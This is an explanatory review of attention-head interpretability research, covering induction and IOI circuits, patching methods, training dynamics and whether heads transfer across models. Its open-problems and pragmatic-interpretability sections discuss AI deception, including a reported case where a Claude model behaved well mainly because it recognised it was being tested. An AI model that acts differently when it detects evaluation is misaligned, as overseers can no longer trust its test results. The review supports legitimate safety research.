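# Research directions for attention-head interpretability: large models, training dynamics and reliable tools

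## What is an attention head, and how is its job identified?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information between positions in a text. At each word, the head assigns weights to that word and the words before it, then carries information from the heavily weighted words to the current word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, while large models have thousands.

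Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have labelled many attention heads by the job they do. Some heads copy names, and others raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, links much of the interest in this work to AI safety, because tests of a model's outputs can miss deceptive behaviour that knowledge of its internals might expose. The survey leaves open whether current methods are good enough for that. Most of the labels come from experiments on small, fully trained models, and how far they apply elsewhere depends partly on how researchers arrived at them.

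### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability of coming next.

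Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component adds stays available to all later components unless something removes it, so a head can read what another head wrote many layers earlier. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without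 interacting.

### What one head computes

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Queries and keys serve only for matching, and values carry the content. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

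$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head, and the division by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works. The function as a whole is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum covers only positions up to $i$, since a model that learns to predict the next token must not see it. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern. The head then mixes the values in these proportions and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

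$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, so an experimenter can remove one head and leave the layer's other heads in place.

Substituting the definitions of $q$, $k$ and $v$ combines the four matrices into two products. The matching score becomes $x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$ and the output becomes $\sum_j A_{ij} (W_O W_V)\, x_j$. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is linear in its input, so the OV circuit is fairly simple to analyze.

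This split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors in models with one layer of heads. A head in such a model can learn that when "keep" appears earlier in the text, "mind" is likely to follow "in" and "bay" is likely to follow "at". But the QK circuit's output depends only on "keep" and the current token ("in" or "at"), and the OV circuit's effect on the possible next tokens depends only on "keep". If the same head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

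### Two heads that continue a pattern

The best-known job belongs to the induction head. Given a text in which A was followed by B, and in which A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". One head cannot do this alone. The position it must find is that of B, and the reason for choosing it is that A stood just before. In the first layer, however, the vector at B holds only B itself and its place in the text. Something has to write the information about A there first, and the job therefore takes two heads in different layers:

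1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back, to A. Its OV circuit copies information about A into the residual stream at B.
2. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from it. The induction head's QK circuit compares this query with what the previous-token head wrote at each position, and the key at B matches.
3. The softmax gives most of the weight to that position.
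4. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head uses the earlier head's output to compute its keys. A later head can also use an earlier head's output to compute its queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition).

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this description into a test that works on any model. They define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model cannot continue from memorised phrases. The first is prefix matching, meaning the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern continued. The second is copying, meaning the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

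The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, a random sequence of length $n$ appears twice, and the score of a head is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}.$$

They take $n = 50$ where the model's context allows it. Position 51 then repeats the token at position 1, and the sum includes the attention from position 51 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02. The score does not measure the OV circuit. Olsson and colleagues noticed that models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they find, so they are not induction heads by the definition. Aoyama and colleagues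 mainly report the score because, in the models they trained, it rose closely together with the heads' contributions to the right logit.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tested how well the four-step account describes real heads in two-layer models without MLPs. Removing a head raises the model's loss, and he measured how much of that increase he could recover by replacing the head's attention with an idealised version. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained even in a model this small.

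### The named heads

Several of the other names come from a single task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task's name is indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads that appear most often in the literature are these:

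- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the present one and copy information about it forward.
- Duplicate-token heads attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. In the IOI sentence they attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on where the first one stands.
- Induction heads continue repeated patterns, as described above.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the last token of the IOI sentence. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John".
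- Name-mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier occurrences of a token that the model is already inclined to predict, and lower its logit.
- Successor heads raise the next item of an ordered series, such as "12" after "11".
- Retrieval heads copy a relevant piece of text from far back in a long prompt into the answer.
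- Function-vector heads respond to prompts that contain several solved examples. They write a compact representation of the task, which the model then applies to a new case.

Many heads place most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. This pattern, called an attention sink, is not itself a job. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. A common explanation is that the first token receives the weight when a head has no match.

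A name of this kind describes what a head does on the inputs where someone studied it. In the IOI sentence, Wang and colleagues found two induction heads whose output other heads use as a marker of the first "John"'s position, not to predict the token after "John".

### Kinds of evidence

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. Kadem and Zheng review the dispute over them in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different patterns can lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. A pattern suggests what a head might do, but researchers have to intervene on the head to find out whether the model's output depends on it.

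A second kind of evidence relies on the final vector of the residual stream being a sum. A researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding matrix to see how much that head directly adds to each token's logit. Wang and colleagues used a version of this to check that name-mover heads copy names. They applied each head's OV circuit to the vector of a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for all three name-mover heads, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the attention pattern alone would not have told the two groups apart. But as Aoyama and colleagues point out, direct contribution to the logits leaves out everything a head does through later layers. S-inhibition heads act by changing other heads' attention,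 so this measure is a poor way to find them.

Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring what changes. The three common methods differ in what replaces the output. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is simple, but the head may never produce zero, and later components may rely on its usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts. This removes whatever varies between the texts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of texts determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different input. The model does produce this value, but it carries details of the other input.

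Activation patching is a more targeted substitution. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance the IOI sentence and a version in which "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to". The correct answer switches from "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, inserts one head's output from the original prompt, and sees how far the logit difference $M$ moves back:

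$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}$$

A value near 0 means that the head's output made no difference, and a value near 1 means that it restored the original behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the two prompts give similar results before patching. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting an output from the altered prompt into the original run and measuring the drop in logit difference.

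A patched head affects everything after it, so the change in output combines the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Path patching separates these effects by inserting the substitute only along a chosen route, such as from one head to the logits or to another head's queries. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI computation backwards. They first patched the direct route to the logits and found three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 (GPT-2's layers run from 0 to 11). They then patched the route into the name-mover heads' queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching the route into the S-inhibition heads' values led them to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads.

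Patching can show what information some heads pass to others. On IOI sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass the S-inhibition heads the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. They took these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal and inserted them into the normal run. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead used outputs from sentences with another name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% of that reference. These heads therefore mainly send a pointer to a position. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on these heads for lack of time, including an analysis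 of the weights that would show how the heads produce the pointer.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Heads that work together form a circuit. A model can be described as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of that graph that accounts for a behaviour. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) notes that some researchers instead use features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors, as nodes. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads in seven classes. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues also count pairs of a head and a position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these pairs.

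Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated or corrupted. With all other heads mean-ablated, the IOI circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact. When they removed all MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

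Other studies set up the test differently. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues include MLPs in the graph, corrupt individual edges with values from a prompt in which the two names swap roles, and look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. So two circuits with similar faithfulness scores may have passed quite different tests.

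Faithfulness also cannot show that a circuit is complete. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore add two criteria. The circuit should respond to the removal of any of its parts as the full model does (completeness), and every part should make a difference (minimality). Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between sufficiency, the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is active, and necessity, the share that disappears when the circuit alone is ablated. One copy of a duplicated mechanism scores high on sufficiency and low on necessity. Such duplicates occur in real models, and they are one of several reasons these tests can mislead. Patching every component in turn also requires a separate run of the model for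 each one, so studies of larger models often use gradient-based estimates.

### Checkpoints

All these tests apply to one fixed set of weights. To follow a head through training, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that its developers saved during training. Many developers publish only the final weights, and research on training has relied on a few open model families.

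The most used model suite is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has 154 checkpoints. Eleven come from the start of training (steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512), and the other 143 come from every thousandth step up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the eleven early checkpoints fall within roughly the first billion tokens of a run of 300 billion.

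That spacing matters because induction heads form abruptly and very early in training. OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also offers a checkpoint every thousand steps. But Aoyama and colleagues point out that its first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads have probably already formed.

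## Which open problems have been proposed for the study of heads?

The published open problems largely follow from the narrow evidence behind the named heads. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-head studies, compiled an early list of concrete questions about training dynamics, the changes inside a model as it learns. Zheng and colleagues end their survey of attention heads with a list of weaknesses and proposals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) combines the views of 29 authors, including Nanda, on the whole field.

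Researchers have proposed these problems for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues ultimately want models to perform better, for instance by strengthening or weakening heads with known functions. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor models for dangerous reasoning, change unwanted behaviour and predict what a model will do in untested situations. Nanda is motivated partly by scientific curiosity, but he also wants to know how a dangerous capability would develop during training.

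### Transfer across models

Researchers have looked for many of the specialised heads in only a few language models or in toy models. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask whether a head that does a certain job in one model has a counterpart in another. They also caution that circuits found on the IOI task, or on a similar task about the colours of objects, may not generalise to other tasks. They propose looking for specialised heads in open-ended question answering, mathematics and tool use. They also ask whether heads can explain why a small change in a prompt's wording sometimes reverses a model's answer.

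Sharkey and colleagues compare interpretability with biology, where researchers study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, in depth and apply the findings and tools to others. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a model to study in this way. A good candidate would be open, cheap to run and representative of many other systems. It would have public training data and repeatable training, and would exist in several copies trained from different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. GPT-2 meets only some of these conditions. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that focusing on toy models, or on narrow tasks in larger ones, could reward methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. They list work on more models and model families as a separate research area. A year later, Barez and colleagues still count transfer beyond transformers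 among the open problems.

Nanda starts with models that should be as similar as possible. A Stanford group released five models of GPT-2 small's size and five of GPT-2 medium's size, each with 600 checkpoints, and the models within each size differ only in their random seed. Nanda asks whether they all learn the IOI task and solve it in the same way. He guesses that they acquire circuits at about the same rate, with some noise, and so agree on easy text and differ on hard text. He also suggests comparing models of similar size from other developers, and small and large models of one family, where he asks whether the small one can do anything the large one cannot.

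A high prefix-matching score in a new model shows only that the attention pattern recurs. Stronger evidence that a head's job transfers between models would come from a test that researchers fix on one model and then apply unchanged to models with other seeds, sizes and developers. The job would transfer if the test found heads in each model and removing them harmed the same behaviour more than removing other heads did, even if the heads had different layers and numbers. It would not transfer to a model that did the task equally well but had no matching heads, or whose matching heads made no difference when removed.

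### Formation during training

Nanda's safety motive concerns phase transitions, in which a model suddenly gains a capability during training. The formation of induction heads is the best-known example. He asks whether a model would become deceptive, or learn a goal that only resembles the intended one, suddenly or gradually. This matters for oversight because a sudden change could fall between two safety checks, while a gradual one might show up in several. He hopes researchers can eventually steer training away from such outcomes, perhaps by adding a measure of the model's internals to the training loss.

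He expects most circuits to form suddenly. A model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, but each circuit contributes only a little to it, so many small jumps could average out to a smooth curve. To check this, he proposes finding heads with recognisable attention patterns, such as attending to the most recent open bracket, and tracking them across checkpoints. The heads of the IOI circuit could be tracked the same way.

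Several of Nanda's proposals concern why a particular head takes on a job. Some heads may start with random weights that happen to suit the job. To test this, a researcher could train four models, find the heads in each that least resemble induction heads, and use them to initialize a new model. Nanda also asks whether the initial weights reveal which two heads will connect first to form the induction mechanism, and whether the same two would still connect first if copied into a different untrained model. If they did, their own weights would matter more than the rest of the model.

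He also asks what happens to heads in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. He hypothesizes that fine-tuning mostly strengthens, weakens and reconnects existing circuits. Researchers could examine this by running the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and patching activations from one into the other. If a few components account for most of the difference, the change is local.

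Sharkey and colleagues call for ways to predict when capabilities will arise. They note that the appearance of induction heads correlates with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They hope eventually to connect such small mechanisms with large-scale patterns in training, including how those patterns change as models grow. This would require methods that describe how a mechanism changes over time, whereas most current methods describe a finished one. They also want to link new capabilities to properties of the training data, and to predict which hidden abilities better prompting or fine-tuning could bring out.

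How sudden a change looks depends partly on how researchers measure and plot it. Nanda points out that accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong, tends to jump more sharply than loss, which reflects the probability of the right answer. A logarithmic time axis also makes a change look more abrupt. Good evidence of a sudden change would be a jump in a continuous measure, plotted on a linear time axis, that occurs between closely spaced checkpoints and in several training runs with different seeds.

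A prediction must also use only information from before the event. Nanda reports that he did not achieve this in his work on grokking, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise. He had some success in predicting when generalisation would begin, but only with a measure he computed from all checkpoints, including later ones. A convincing predictor of head formation would give the time in advance, in a training run that nobody had used to develop the predictor.

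Even then, the result would tell us about deception only by analogy. A direct answer would need checkpoints from a model saved while it was becoming deceptive during training. Nanda himself doubts that training dynamics are essential to understanding a finished system, and gives priority to the most advanced existing models. A head's history might still matter if models are full of what he calls "vestigial organs", leftovers from early training that no longer serve a purpose. He also sees a risk that partial insights into training would help developers build better models faster while those models remain poorly understood.

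### Reliable and scalable tools

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They recommend testing an account of a component with a method other than the one that produced it. Among the tests they list are these:

- The account predicts how the component will respond to new inputs, or what will change when someone ablates it.
- It predicts unusual failures, or allows a researcher to write an input that makes the model fail.
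- A researcher can use it to build a replacement part by hand, and the model still works.
- The method behind the account gives the right answer on a model whose mechanism is already known.
- The account helps with a practical task, ideally more than competing methods do.

Researchers know the mechanisms of few trained models, but they can build models with known mechanisms by compiling a simple program into a transformer's weights or training a model to follow a prescribed causal structure. Sharkey and colleagues see such models as a basis for benchmarks that would compare whole interpretability methods.

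Circuit discovery has been criticised for its choice of tasks as well as its tools. Researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are simple to define, which gives a misleading idea of how hard the work would be on an arbitrary behaviour. A circuit that reproduces average performance on such a task may also describe individual examples poorly. It is unclear how accurate gradient-based estimates of patching are, though they take less compute than patching itself. Existing automated searches find the relevant components but don't describe what each one does.

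Zheng and colleagues add that most studies examine heads one at a time, and that no framework explains how all of a model's heads work together. They also want a theoretical basis, because an experiment may confirm a hypothesis about a circuit without showing whether the mechanism is a coincidence of the model studied. They propose, among other things, experiments that test whether a mechanism can be divided further. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that the head is a natural unit, since one head may do several unrelated things.

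A benchmark could answer part of the reliability question. Some researchers would build models with known mechanisms, and others, without being told the mechanisms, would try to recover them and reject plausible but false alternatives. Failing this test would cast serious doubt on a method, but passing would prove less, because a compiled program may be much tidier than a trained model. The method should therefore also predict the effects of new interventions on ordinary models. For methods that save compute by estimating the effects of patching, the decisive test is to compare estimated and exact effects for a sample of heads in a large model. The estimate is good enough if it finds the heads that exact patching finds, including those whose role other heads can take over.

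### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

All these proposals assume that a detailed account of a model's components is worth having. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his team explain why they stopped pursuing a complete account. They still study models' internals, but they now start with a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure progress on a "proxy task" that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

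Their case rests partly on disappointing results so far. Removing a component can give an unclear answer because others may compensate. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Recent systems also work through long chains of reasoning, conversations and calls to other software, and a circuit for one next-token prediction explains little of this. The team's impression is that earlier work has found what legible structure a network has, but not its long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead, according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with him.

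The Google DeepMind team's main example involves Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped showing misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, but largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, some of the misaligned behaviour returned. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the mechanism. The Google DeepMind team notes that the vector might itself have carried concepts related to misalignment, but considers this unlikely. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) draws on the same case.

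This position is awkward for much of the research on heads. The Google DeepMind team holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. But the team does not ask for such work to stop, and it calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several. A proxy task can also be as modest as correctly predicting from a hypothesis how a certain intervention will affect behaviour.

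In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, defends the original goal. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, which reveals a little at a time, whereas a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. This advantage would matter most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as with a model that hides its aims. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will fail.

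Gao argues that progress towards full understanding can be measured by testing circuits under increasingly strict standards of faithfulness. He says every existing method scores zero under the strictest ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could see it as support for DeepMind. He also does not defend the head as the unit of explanation. He treats the IOI circuit as an old baseline and prefers newer circuits made of single neurons and single channels within heads, in models that his team trained to be easy to interpret. He guesses that the approach could extend to existing models.

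A commenter under Gao's essay objects that no person can keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one specific question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere. Self-repair and heads that push the model away from the right answer make such structure hard to rule out. If the goal is only to find explanations that are more robust than the alternatives, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic approach.

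A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the opposite complaint, arguing that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomes the change of course and calls the outcome foreseeable. The Google DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and recommends limiting it to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can validate the findings.

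*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticises research that keeps the field's tools but judges success by a chosen downstream metric. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), want to judge the field by whether its insights lead to decisions and interventions outside it. By that standard, knowing a head's job is useful if it lets someone do something they could not otherwise do as well. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. That gain in model design came from a mechanism that researchers first worked out in very small models, and it does not show that a complete account of a large model would be worth the effort.

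## Do heads found in small models also exist in large ones?

If the same heads recur in every language model, researchers can study them in small models with less compute and expect much of what they learn to hold in large ones. Otherwise, it makes more sense to develop methods that work directly on large models. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes roughly this choice.

In tests so far, the types of head found in small models have carried over well to large ones. The algorithm that several heads carry out together to do the IOI task has also carried over within one model family. The heads' relative depth in the network is less predictable, and larger models tend to use more heads for the same task.

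### What makes two heads the same?

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Nothing makes the first head in layer 3 of one model correspond to the first head in layer 3 of another, even if both models have the same architecture and training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore proposes five ways in which heads or circuits in different models might correspond:

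- Function: they pass the same test for a job, wherever they sit.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

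The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their function, timing, connections and gene expression even though individual nervous systems differ in detail. Trott treats a shared function as the only strict requirement and the other four criteria as further grounds for confidence. A head's type depends on its function, and an algorithm that several heads carry out together also depends on the relations between them. The criteria don't include the number of heads, which circuit studies measure separately.

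Induction heads meet four of the five criteria. They pass the same functional test in models of many sizes, form at similar times, depend on previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that they recur reliably because continuing a repeated sequence helps any model that learns to predict the next token, and because their definition refers only to tokens and their order, not to a human concept. If this is right, heads that track simple patterns should recur across models more reliably than heads that researchers have defined through a particular task.

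Trott tried out the scheme on previous-token heads, or "1-back" heads, in four small Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size exists in nine versions with different random seeds. Trott gave every version sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, and scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

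$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1).$$

The study then followed the highest score in each model through training. The timing was very similar everywhere. A single curve fitted to all the models explains 95% of the variance in the highest score, and it rises between steps 512 and 2,000, after roughly one to four billion tokens. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size have an average correlation of 0.99, and those of different sizes 0.95. (Curves that stay low and then rise once will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.)

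The position of the heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers generally attended less to the preceding token. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not.

Larger models also developed the pattern slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. Part of this may be an artefact, because each model's score is the maximum over all its heads. Larger models have more heads, so their maximum would tend to be higher even if the typical head were no different. The differences in onset are also based on few measurements, since Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The study measured only attention, not what these heads contribute to predictions. It was also meant to be an easy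 case, with a simple kind of head in closely related models.

### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Gould and colleagues tested for successor heads over a much wider range of models. Their test uses only the model's weights. It takes the embedding of a token $t$, passes it through the first MLP, then through the head's OV circuit, and finally through the unembedding matrix:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

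This estimates how the head would directly change the logits if it attended only to $t$. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day of the week. Gould and colleagues repeated this for numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals, letters, and days and months in full and abbreviated form. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

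The criterion is fairly loose. About two-thirds of the tokens in the basic list are numerals, so a head could qualify on numerals alone, though Gould and colleagues give separate scores for each series in three of the models. The test also doesn't check where the head attends. Gould and colleagues examined ordinary text as well, and found that the heads help predict, for example, the next number in a numbered list. Tigges and colleagues later wrote their own version of the test, because the original code was not public, and found successor heads in Pythia's circuits.

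Successor heads in different models may use similar internal representations as well as produce similar outputs. Gould and colleagues examined the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B with a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a vector down into a few active features. The feature that mattered most for producing a numeral's successor was usually shared with other numerals ending in the same digit. They then trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from the representations of numerals. When they applied it to the other series, where it had to identify "February" as item 2, for example, it was right in 94 of 102 cases. So the head seems to receive an abstract position in a series, which it can advance by one whether the series consists of months or numbers. Gould and colleagues report similar features in models of other sizes and architectures.

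Retrieval heads have been found in larger models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token when the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

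$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They studied models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), as well as Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. In every model, about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

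When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also worsened written step-by-step reasoning and answers to questions about recent news articles. It made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. The evidence that this type of head recurs across models is stronger for retrieval heads than for previous-token heads, because Wu and colleagues tested causal effects while Trott measured only attention.

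Models that descend from the same base model mostly share individual heads. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of all heads in a base model with those in versions trained further on long texts or for chat, and found correlations above 0.8. Mixtral, presumably built from Mistral-7B, also kept that model's pattern of scores. Between model families, however, the correlation was below 0.1.

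Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the families' separate training. But a low correlation would not show that the families lack matching heads, because matching heads could be numbered differently within their layers. Comparing heads by function and relative depth would be more informative. Differences between families could also stem from design choices such as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

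Attention looks much more similar across model families when it is averaged over heads. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, averaged the attention patterns of all heads in each layer and combined the layers into one map per text. They trained an image classifier on maps from some models to recognise which text each map came from, then tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. Across 12 models, accuracy exceeded 90% in several settings. Different models evidently gather information from a given text in similar ways overall, but the averaged maps cannot show whether they use similar heads to do it.

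### The algorithm for the IOI task

Two models could contain the same types of head and still connect them differently. Tigges and colleagues addressed this with circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

- IOI, with 70 examples.
- Gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she". This task also had 70 examples.
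- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should give a number above 32. There were 200 examples.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". There were again 200 examples.

At each checkpoint, they used a gradient-based estimate of each connection's importance to search for a circuit that met their 80% threshold. They then scored the heads in the IOI and greater-than circuits with existing tests for induction, successor, copy-suppression and name-mover heads.

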